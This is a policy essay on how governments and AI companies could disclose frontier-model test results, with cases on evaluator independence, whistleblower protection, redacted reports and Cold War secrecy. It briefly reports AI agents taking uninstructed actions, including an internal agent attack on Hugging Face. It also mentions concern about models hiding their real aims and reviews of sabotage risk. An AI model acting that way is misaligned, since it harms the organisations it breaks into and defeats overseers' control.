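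METR takes no payment for these assessments, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits at OpenAI. It has also acknowledged the pressure to preserve its access to companies, including in its Frontier Risk Report. Wijk and colleagues admit that a fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. Accenture looks less independent of Anthropic. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

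Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors, and that difference matters more than how many files they can open. But public appointment doesn't prevent capture. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that her superiors fired her in 2012 because she wouldn't soften a finding. The Reserve Bank denied it. For AI, it might be better if a public office assigned evaluators, charged developers for them, and moved each one to another company after a year or two. The office could still be captured, but no single company could end an awkward investigation.

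Even overseers with full legal powers can lack the technical skill they need. After the 2009 violations, the NSA told the surveillance court that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the telephone-records system. The court's eleven judges, who had other jobs, were unlikely to understand it either. Legislators face the same difficulty with AI, and Congress abolished its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Legislators can still be useful without rerunning tests themselves. A committee could hire an independent evaluator to look for errors, then examine for itself who made the decision and whether the reasons were sound.

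Every additional reader of a secret could leak it. Anthropic keeps its model designs from METR partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work. Precautions like these place little burden on an evaluator. The telephone-records leak came from a contractor inside the NSA, not from the agency's overseers, some of whom had known about the program for years and kept quiet.

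### Leaving it to individuals

When a secret is deep, the first warning often has to come from an employee, and employees have reason to be nervous about giving one. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three people. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

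Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute exposes a gap in the law. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act, or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The protected recipients don't include the press or embedded evaluators, so an engineer who tells METR about a hidden problem must rely on the company's permission or another law. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, while Apollo must notify OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list.

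The Act requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If employees show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports. But an employee who works on sales or chip design may fall outside these provisions, even if they are the one who notices a problem.

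A federal bill would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Jay Obernolte introduced a version in the House. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the industry who report dangers or violations to their managers, regulators or Congress, with remedies including reinstatement and double back pay. Workers couldn't sign away these rights in a contract. The Senate sent the bill to committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before January.

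Neither law would allow an employee to publish classified test results. Intelligence staff and contractors can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees, but some people who tried official routes have still suffered for it. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained about a surveillance programme to his superiors, an inspector general and congressional staff before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. Their case collapsed in 2011 and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but by then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple shop.

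A system that works only when someone accepts a risk like that is unfair. It is also unreliable, because one frightened person has to judge alone how much to reveal, and may reveal far too much or nothing. Stronger inspectors and committees would leave fewer people facing that choice, and money could help those who still do. In large cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would be only $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher would give up in pay and shares within a year.

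## How could a report inform the public without exposing dangerous detail?

Agencies and companies can decide in advance which facts to publish, when, and in how much detail, whereas an employee who finds something alarming has to decide alone, and often in a hurry, what to reveal. Most reporting designs proposed or tried so far depend on separating facts that would normally appear in the same document.

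### Public thresholds and secret tests

For decades, the US government has published export control thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, so that companies can work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests doing the same for frontier AI. Officials would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, such as automated hacking, but not the test questions.

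De Mooy accepts that a security review before release can be reasonable. She would judge the White House framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model covered? A developer should be able to predict this before it finishes training the model.
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? She wants a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
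3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria? In August about 100 organisations had it, and the government had published no criteria.
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong? It should get written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to a different authority.
5. What will the public learn, and when?

At minimum, she proposes yearly unclassified figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Congress would get an unclassified summary, and the public would get prompt notice, with a stated basis, whenever a review led to a restriction. An agency that failed to report would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. If it kept failing, Congress would have to decide whether to renew the scheme.

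It's hard to see how an attacker could use yearly figures, but they also wouldn't tell a hospital much about a model it is thinking of buying. Release by default has a risk too, because a small testing office may run out of time. The figures should count those cases separately, or readers will assume that the models passed. De Mooy's questions are good ones, though as a policy consultant she may benefit from a published process, which gives outside experts more work than one that officials settle in private calls.

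The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises another problem. The NSA's director helps set the secret standard and also decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard, and that a civilian agency publish the criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

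### One report in several versions

Anthropic has written some of its risk reports in two versions, a full one and a redacted one for the public, and shown both to METR. After reading one such report on the risk of sabotage by a model, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's published reasons justified the redactions on balance. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for METR's 2026 review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators read five passages omitted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. The evaluators tried to mark each conclusion that rested on evidence readers couldn't see.

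Anyone who reads such a report and its review gets the reasons for the redactions and an outsider's opinion of them. California's law guarantees only the reasons, and the outside opinion still depends on Anthropic choosing to invite a reviewer.

Readers also benefit from a list of what a report leaves out. Sato, who works at METR, described the kinds of material that were cut from one METR report after OpenAI reviewed it, including longer extracts from a model's reasoning. Sato said the cuts hadn't changed the conclusions. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned only the redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It could instead have numbered and categorized every cut, which would rarely help an attacker.

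### Dates, counts and sealed findings

Anthropic also puts software flaws on record before revealing them. Its online ledger has an entry for each flaw its models have found, which at first shows only a date and a hash of the details. When the company later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Anthropic therefore can't quietly rewrite a finding, and an entry it never explains stays visible on the list. One weakness is that the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it posted the hash.

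A government could do the same with its model reviews by publishing a hash of each full report on the day the review ends. The hash would need random characters, which Hoskinson's post about the lattice paper lacked. Citizens would learn only that a report existed, but officials couldn't alter it later without someone noticing.

A sealed report also needs an opening date. Anthropic aims to share details of software flaws after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, or after a repair, unless it finds a compelling security reason to act differently. With a default date, anyone who wants more delay has to ask for it. If no repair is possible, as with some biological methods, someone outside the agency could decide afresh on that date whether to publish, instead of the report being published automatically.

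Even short reporting delays matter in this field. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July, and thezvi remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month now seems like quite a while.

Publishing counts is the easiest of these measures, but the counts need clear definitions. In late May, Anthropic listed 97 flaws that it knew programmers had repaired. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found over 10,000 serious flaws and that programmers had repaired 14% of them by 22 May, which would be about 1,400. Perhaps the percentage referred only to flaws Anthropic had already reported to programmers. A reader trying to judge whether defenders were keeping up would reach very different conclusions from the two figures.

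### Telling defenders first

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) adapts the practice of reporting software flaws to cover AI capabilities. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside tester, would report a dangerous capability to a clearing centre, preferably inside the US government. The centre would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to "defenders", such as a cybersecurity agency, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the capability becomes publicly known.

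In their example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The centre alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, which confirms the finding, and the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find flaws that need fixing. A year later, an adversary builds a similar model and achieves very little with it. The example is optimistic, since it gives defenders a year and assumes that owners install the fixes.

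O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom thought the definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies that fear liability might flood the centre with trivial reports, and others might report nothing. People who discover dangerous capabilities also face legal risks. Someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them, and checking whether a model can design an illegal drug might mean making the drug. Without a trusted place to report, some people will post their discoveries online.

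Policy researchers wrote the paper, and their interviewees included people from governments and AI companies, the groups that would be told first. The cyber example has no step for telling the public, but the plan would work just as well if it set a date for doing so.

Part of such a system now exists. On 16 October 2026, three federal bodies asked developers to voluntarily report "control incidents" and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and to tell the public "as early as feasible" where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. But the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident is one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The request therefore wouldn't cover a model that showed it could break into a test network when its testers told it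 to.

Information also has to reach developers. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat centre because the government's knowledge of who is seeking dangerous capabilities remains classified, and there is no established channel for sharing such information about biology.

### Models that never leave the company

Defenders can prepare for a capability only if someone reports it, and a company may prefer to keep its strongest model to itself. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers such secrecy the main danger. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

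Kokotajlo guessed that companies already waited three to nine months before announcing a new capability, and expected the gap to grow. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks these groups would probably miss a system that was hiding its real aims, and that if the system did obey them, they would hold more power than anyone should.

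He used to believe that openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they are racing anyway and that foreign spies will find out, so secrecy mainly works against the public. His example is the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Once a model reached a certain score, he would have its developer publish its best internal results on every capability it tracks, but not the model itself. The developer would also publish a "safety case", a document arguing that the model doesn't endanger the public, and let employees criticise the safety case openly. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the company uses internally.

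The last proposal is the riskiest. If each of 10,000 researchers had a one in 10,000 chance of misusing the access, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Monitoring could reduce that risk, but someone with access to a strong hacking model has the capability itself and doesn't need a description of it. Kokotajlo's other proposals are much safer. He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and that the same small group would still make the decisions. He is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a secretive race goes badly, so this argument supports his own forecast.

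OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is more cautious. It proposes that the government test the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Companies would also publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, but could redact them to protect security, trade secrets and "proprietary information", a term that could cover a great deal.

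For models that stay inside the company, the paper proposes sending outside assessors' findings to CAISI, without requiring anyone to publish them. But it would have companies describe in their public transparency reports how they track progress towards AI that improves itself. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) repeated that companies should have to track this progress publicly. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work, and that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Publishing these figures has caused no known harm, which weakens the case for keeping similar ones secret. But OpenAI chose what to measure, and outsiders can't check the figures.

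OpenAI's position on incidents has also changed. Its June paper covered incidents involving "deployed models". After the company's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, Lehane (2026) wrote on its behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should have to notify any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into during development. He did not specify which other incidents companies would have to report to the federal government. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes that near-miss reports go to "authorities".

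OpenAI has an interest in this proposal because it wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, and a duty to publish would also bind its competitors. Tech Policy Press noted that one of OpenAI's 2026 papers proposed concepts the company had helped defeat in California. That is a reason to read the proposal's exceptions closely, though it could serve OpenAI's interests and still be a good idea.

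### An invented model called Tern

Suppose a law lets the government delay a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. The law names this capability, and the test stays secret. On 1 March, testers find that Tern, an unreleased model from a company called Larkfield, succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. It does so by using an unknown flaw in a backup program that many hospitals run. Everyone can already read the rules, and the other facts could go out like this:

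| Who hears | When | What they are told | Who can appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials and the program's maker | 2 March | "Tern broke in 6 times out of 20. Here is the flaw it used." Officials also get the full test records. | Larkfield, to a panel independent of the testers |
| Outside evaluators | 4 March | "Here are all 20 attempts and the scoring rules. Tell us by 18 March if you disagree." | Any evaluator, to the legislative committee |
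| Legislators, in closed session | 8 March | "Tern can attack hospitals through one product. We expect a repair in six weeks. We propose a limited release." | Members of either party, who can demand a second test |
| Hospitals, including those in allied countries | 15 March | "Switch off remote access to your backups until we write again." | A hospital refused early access to Tern, to the panel |
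| The public and all other states | 15 March | "A new model, Tern, can break into some well-defended networks. Larkfield has not released it. We are withholding one software flaw until 30 May at the latest, unless the panel extends this. Hospitals have instructions." | Any citizen, to the panel, which can read everything |

On 31 March the public would get a notice that named the director of testing and gave the decision: "Larkfield may give Tern to security teams but not to general customers before 1 July. The director of testing decided this because most hospitals need until June to install the repair. Two of five outside evaluators wanted a longer delay." By 30 May the government would publish the flaw, or the panel would explain in general terms why it had allowed more time.

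Hospitals and the public get the warning on the same day because a message to thousands of hospitals will leak. Attackers will learn that some hospital software has a flaw, and a few may start looking for it. That is a real risk, but if the government told no one until the flaw was repaired, hospitals would have no protection against an attacker who found it independently. The exact success rate can stay private, since hospitals don't need it to follow the instruction.

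### Who should choose the categories?

Someone has to decide which information is secret, such as success rates, and which is public, such as decisions. Security agencies understand the dangers best, but secrecy also protects them from criticism. An agency that decides what is secret can also decide which risks count. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice said that the Trump administration was treating model safety as a security matter needing executive discretion, and that this overshadowed risks to privacy and civil rights.

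Legislators have a better claim to decide, because voters can remove them, but they can't meet every time a model gains a new capability. An independent board could add temporary categories and hear appeals. It would need enough staff and firm deadlines to avoid a backlog like that of the existing panel for classification appeals, which has more than 1,200 cases waiting.

Citizens' panels could help with the value judgements. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, and members hear from experts before making recommendations. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two British juries of 18 people, who spent five days considering whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanations at least as much in recruitment and criminal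 justice. Belgium convened a larger panel of 60 citizens on AI in 2024.

The British juries suggest that ordinary people can distinguish between cases instead of demanding openness in every one. But 36 jurors are a small sample, and they weren't discussing military secrets. In its April list, OpenAI recommends representative public input on how AI systems are designed and aligned, but doesn't mention what companies should disclose. A panel could consider that question without security clearance by working through invented cases like Tern. For example, it might discuss how long a hospital patient should have to wait to hear about a flaw.

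A sensible arrangement would have the legislature set the categories and time limits after hearing from such a panel, the board apply them, and agencies supply the evidence of harm. The panel shouldn't have the final say, because nobody can vote its members out and whoever writes its briefing papers has a lot of influence over it.

### Fragments, thresholds and vague summaries

Facts that are each safe to publish can reveal a secret when combined. An attacker who reads the Tern notice might start with 200 programs that hospitals commonly use. The notice's instruction to switch off remote access narrows the list to the 30 that have it. If a list of early-access partners includes the makers of only three of those, the attacker can easily search the three that remain.

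One office should therefore read all the planned releases together, including the partner list and the maker's repair notes. For Tern, it could publish the criteria for partners immediately and withhold the names until the repair. A developer should also publish the same redacted report everywhere, because someone could fill in the gaps by comparing differing California and New York versions. Officials can always claim that a fact might be dangerous in combination with others, so they should have to describe the particular combination to the appeals panel, as in the example of the 200 programs.

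A different weakness of thresholds is that developers can learn to stay under them. De Mooy points out that companies can train with slightly less computing power than the limit, or improve a model after training with methods that use very little. Companies can also avoid Kokotajlo's trigger, which depends on a test score, by not running the test.

OpenAI's data show how easily work can shift to models that a rule doesn't cover. In August, it restricted research on its Astra model to more secure facilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to models outside the restrictions. This wasn't evasion, but a company facing a legal threshold would have an even stronger reason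 to switch. Testing each developer's strongest internal model every three months, whatever its score or size, would make the threshold harder to avoid. Secret test questions also help if the testers replace them often.

Summaries can also be too vague to act on. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticized the cybersecurity section of Claude Mythos Preview's system card for omitting the number of unknown flaws, their severity breakdown and the false-alarm rate. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details at launch, when over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. That reason doesn't apply to totals or false-alarm rates, and Anthropic later published some of the missing figures in its ledger.

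Testing a draft summary on two groups would be better than having a law list the figures it must contain, because a summary could include every required figure and still be useless. A few hospital technicians would read the draft and say what they would do the next morning, while a team of hired hackers would spend several days trying to find the flaw from the same text. If the technicians don't know what to do, the summary needs more detail, and if the hackers find the flaw, it needs less. Sometimes both will happen, and the government will then have to give hospitals the missing detail by telephone.

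## Does openness between states depend on democracy at home?

In the Tern example, most foreign governments learned about the model from the same short notice as the public. A rival government might doubt the notice, because the testers could have understated what Tern can do, or Larkfield could have a second model that the notice left out. The rival would have more reason to believe the notice if it thought someone inside the country would expose a false one.

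This suggests that governments can trust each other's disclosures only where citizens, journalists and opposition politicians are free to contradict the government. If so, democracy at home has to come before openness between states. But one can also argue for the opposite order, because governments justify secrecy at home by pointing to rivals abroad, so citizens may learn little until states have opened up to each other. The two arguments can't both hold in their strictest form, because if each kind of openness required the other first, neither could begin.

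### Why a democracy's word might count for more

Kant also argued in *On Perpetual Peace* that republics are more likely to keep the peace. He defined a republic as a state with representatives and a separation between those who make the laws and those who carry them out. He reasoned that citizens who have to consent to a war will hesitate, since they will do the fighting, pay the costs and inherit the debt. A ruler who owns the state, he thought, can start a war for petty reasons because he gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties.

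Kant's argument explains why a republic might want peace, but a rival also needs a way to tell what the republic wants. In *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform*, Schultz (1999) compared two explanations of how democracy affects a crisis. The first is Kant's view that voters restrain their leaders, and the second is that democratic politics reveals what leaders intend.

The second explanation relies on "audience costs". *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) describes these as the penalty a leader suffers for backing down in public. Suppose a leader who doesn't want a war threatens one over a disputed island. Half the time the other side gives in, and he gains something worth 10. Otherwise he backs down. If he loses 2 by backing down, the bluff is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 on average, so he bluffs. If angry voters would remove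 him from office, which he counts as a loss of 20, the bluff is worth −5 and he keeps quiet. A threat from a leader who answers to voters is therefore better evidence that he means it.

Schultz added that opposition parties supply a second source of information. If voters don't want a war, the opposition has a reason to say so, and foreigners will hear it. If the opposition supports the government's threat of war, foreigners have more reason to take it seriously.

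The two explanations predict opposite responses from a threatened state. If voters mainly restrain their leaders, the state should often resist a democracy, because it doubts that the democracy will fight. If democratic politics mainly reveals intentions, the state should resist less. Schultz examined military disputes from 1816 to 1980 and found that states were less likely to respond with force when a democracy threatened them. The difference was about as large as that between threats from minor and major powers. Schultz also tested whether democracies had simply picked targets that were unlikely to fight back, and tentatively ruled this out.

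Evidence for audience costs themselves is harder to find. Schultz admitted that it isn't clear why voters would punish a bluff, since bluffing is sometimes sensible. Political scientists who later examined the crises since 1945 found hardly any in which fear of such punishment played a leading part, partly because leaders avoid making threats they can't take back. Many dictators also have colleagues who can remove them, and statistical evidence suggests that most autocracies can make threats about as credibly as democracies can.

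A larger problem is that disclosures are harder to check than threats. Everyone can see when a government threatens war and then backs down, but a claim such as "we have no secret weapons programme" may go untested for decades. Opposition politicians can contradict it only if they know the truth and dare to say so. Senator Wyden, for example, kept quiet about the NSA's telephone records programme even after hearing an official deny it. Until Snowden's leak, free elections and a free press gave foreign governments no way to judge whether the denial was true. Whether a disclosure is credible therefore depends heavily on how deep the secret is, in Pozen's sense of how many people know and how much their interests differ.

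### Reliable partners and confusing signals

Agreements between states usually last longer than crises, so there is more time for deception to come out. In *Reliable Partners*, Lipson argues that constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage" because outsiders can observe their politics and because these states can't easily bluff or launch surprise attacks. A democracy that is thinking of breaking an agreement will probably debate it openly, and Lipson counts this as a benefit to the other side, which gets time to protect itself.

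The evidence on alliances is less favourable. Alliances between democracies do last longer, but *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* argues that this is because democracies gain the most from putting their promises in writing. Needing a written commitment doesn't necessarily make a state more trustworthy. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attribute the reliability of alliances to geopolitical circumstances and to how many opportunities members have to break their promises.

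Open politics can also mislead foreigners. Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises between 1812 and 1969 in which neither side wanted war, although four ended in war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, they found that openness often made matters worse. In 1967 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, read press reports of belligerent statements by some Israeli leaders and of a divided Israeli public, and he concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. He had access to so much information that he could find support for whatever he already believed.

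In 1898 Britain and France, which both had fairly free newspapers, nearly fought over territory on the upper Nile. Journalists on each side reported unauthorised opinions and gave more space to threats than to conciliatory remarks. Secret diplomatic exchanges helped the two governments avoid a war.

Seven crises are too few to show that openness usually does harm, and Lord herself thinks it is good for international politics on balance. The findings also concern predicting what a government will decide, as Nasser was trying to do, and a noisy debate can make that harder. But one engineer who has worked at a factory can settle whether it exists, regardless of the political debate.

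### The factories that nobody reported

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and, at about the same time, began a large programme to make new ones with genetic engineering. Five military sites worked on the weapons, as did nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many of the institutes and factories belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation.

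In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but no Soviet newspaper could investigate and no opposition party could demand an inquiry.

Western governments first grasped the scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain during a trip abroad. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. His obituary in The Guardian (2001) reported that he told interviewers he hadn't known for a long time that his work violated the treaty. Britain and the United States protested to Moscow, but Soviet leaders decided to continue the concealment, according to documents described in the National Security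 Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

A second senior scientist, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992, and that year President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had broken the treaty. Russian officials have since resumed denying it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that the official documents are still classified and that no military officer who ran the programme has admitted its purpose. Historians rely mostly on defectors, on scientists who stayed in Russia and later published or gave interviews, and on Russian investigative reporters. Even Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about the highest-level decisions, although military colleagues sometimes revealed details by accident.

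The Soviet case suggests that a closed country can't make trustworthy disclosures, but it doesn't settle the question. For 17 years the Soviet government told the world it was keeping a treaty, and nobody inside the country could safely contradict it. The treaty also had no inspectors. Because a free press and foreign inspection were both missing, the case can't show which would have been enough to expose the programme.

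Some of the later resistance to inspection came from a democracy. In 2001 the United States rejected both a proposed system of checks for the treaty and the negotiations that had produced it. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that this surprised many other governments. American officials argued that the system wouldn't catch cheats and would let them claim to comply. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they also said that it would expose biotechnology companies' business secrets and information about American defences against germ warfare. AI companies and security agencies now give much the same reasons for withholding test results.

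### Citizens as inspectors

Pasechnik had to leave his country to report a violation. Some advocates of disarmament have proposed letting people do this legally without leaving, known as citizen reporting or societal verification. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944, wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to give every citizen the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority. Each country would have to write that right and duty into its own law, so that it couldn't prosecute someone for obeying the treaty.

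Citizen reporting is attractive because people notice things that cameras and satellites miss. A technician may know what a building is for, or that the managers cleared out a room before the inspectors came. She only has to tell the inspectors where to look, not prove anything, and this also limits the harm from malicious or mistaken reports.

The Soviet case suggests that people rarely report a secret programme when doing so is dangerous. Estimates of the programme's workforce run as high as 65,000. If 30,000 people worked on it at any one time between 1972 and 1989, that adds up to about half a million person-years before one of them, Pasechnik, came forward. At that rate, if 200 people knew about a secret AI project, the chance that any of them would report it within a year would be about 0.04%. If legal protection raised each person's chance of reporting to 1% a year, and they decided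 independently, the chance that at least one would report would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The calculation is crude, partly because many Soviet workers didn't know what they were working on. Still, it suggests that the danger of reporting can matter far more than the number of people who know. A project that hands most of its research to AI agents may also have very few people who could report it.

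Elections and newspapers don't guarantee that reporting is safe. In 1929, when Germany was a democracy, the German magazine *Die Weltbühne* published an article about secret work on military aircraft, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. In 1931 a court sentenced the article's author and the magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison for revealing military secrets. The article had informed the foreign governments that the treaty was meant to protect, and the German state treated this as treachery. A democracy may refuse to give citizen reporting the specific legal protection it needs. An autocracy could in theory grant that protection, but few people there would dare rely on it.

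### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted openness to begin with relations between states. He learned of the atomic bomb project in 1943, after escaping from occupied Denmark, and soon concluded that the bomb would start an arms race unless the United States and Britain told the Soviet Union about it before using it.

*Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) contains the memoranda Bohr wrote for American leaders during and after the war. In the first, from July 1944, he argued that a permanent threat to everyone's safety might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. Governments had begun this kind of work in secret partly because they feared being left behind. To prevent a secret race, they would have to open their factories and military preparations to each other, and they wouldn't do that without a guarantee of common security.

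At first Bohr expected openness to form part of an agreement to control atomic energy. By 1948 negotiations had failed, and he decided that openness had to come first. He urged the United States to offer full access to information about conditions and technical developments if other countries would do the same. He thought the country with the lead should make the offer because it had the most valuable information to share. He wrote that even a refusal would be useful, because a government that refused would in effect confess that it lacked confidence in its own cause.

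Bohr's efforts went badly from the start. Aaserud (2006), in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, describes Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill in May 1944 as a disaster in which Churchill hardly let him explain himself. President Roosevelt seemed much more sympathetic that August. But the two leaders soon agreed to have Bohr investigated in case he leaked information to the Russians, and Churchill wrote that Bohr ought to be confined. Bohr put his ideas to the American secretary of state in 1948, again in private and without success. He published the open letter on 9 June 1950, sixteen days before the Korean War began.

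Suvorov (1985) notes in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* that the letter was not published in Russian until 1985. That year, the University of Copenhagen held the first of five conferences inspired by the letter. The latest, in 2025, included artificial intelligence among its topics.

During the war Bohr could lobby only in secret, and Roosevelt and Churchill could easily end a campaign that voters had never heard of. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, an article under his name in *The Times* set out the essence of his views but left out his approaches to the two leaders. Aaserud notes that he kept approaching statesmen in confidence even after secrecy no longer required it. He didn't describe these private efforts publicly until the open letter.

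It is also unclear whether Bohr put openness between states before openness at home, because his open world would have required much of the domestic change that it was supposed to lead to. He wanted each country to have free access to information about every aspect of life in the others, and he wrote that citizens can work together for the common good only if they know the conditions in their own country. He acknowledged that countries developing "in temporary seclusion" would have to change their practices more than others. Stalin would have had to let foreigners, and eventually his own subjects, learn things that he imprisoned people for discussing.

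Even a government willing to be open might have had good reason to refuse. A country with few missiles may keep them safe by hiding them, so telling a stronger rival where they are could invite an attack. *The Limits of Transparency*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes Lord's warning that information about military weakness can encourage "aggression by the strong against the weak". The Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised supporters of nuclear disarmament for treating it as obvious that more openness always brings more security.

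### Does secrecy at home end when rivalry fades?

No government made Bohr's offer, so the best evidence is indirect. If rivalry abroad sustains secrecy at home, secrecy should decline when the rivalry does. It did decline somewhat after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two years later, in December 1993, the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, disclosed 204 unannounced nuclear tests and released information about radiation experiments on human subjects. Her department had held much of this information for decades, and she could now argue that the reason for hiding it no longer applied.

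But the United States has also published nuclear secrets without waiting for Russia to do the same. In May 2010 it announced it had 5,113 warheads in its stockpile. Russia didn't publish a comparable figure. American officials evidently thought they could inform their own citizens, and set an example, without losing much militarily.

Governments sometimes keep secrets from their own citizens that the enemy already knows. In 1969 and 1970 American aircraft secretly bombed Cambodia, and officers falsified records to hide it. The North Vietnamese troops being bombed and the Cambodians living nearby knew about the attacks, but most members of Congress and the American public did not. Officials had diplomatic reasons for the secrecy, but it also spared them a domestic argument about widening the war. Ending a rivalry removes one reason for secrecy, but a government that also wants to avoid criticism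 will probably look for another.

### Open to inspectors, closed to the public

States often show each other things that they don't show their citizens. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspections (Carnegie Moscow Center, *Uncovering the Undeclared*, 2017). The rule is the same for dictatorships and democracies. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check each country's records of its nuclear material against their own measurements. The agency's agreements with governments require it to protect commercial secrets and other confidential information. It publishes its conclusions each year but keeps most of the underlying data confidential.

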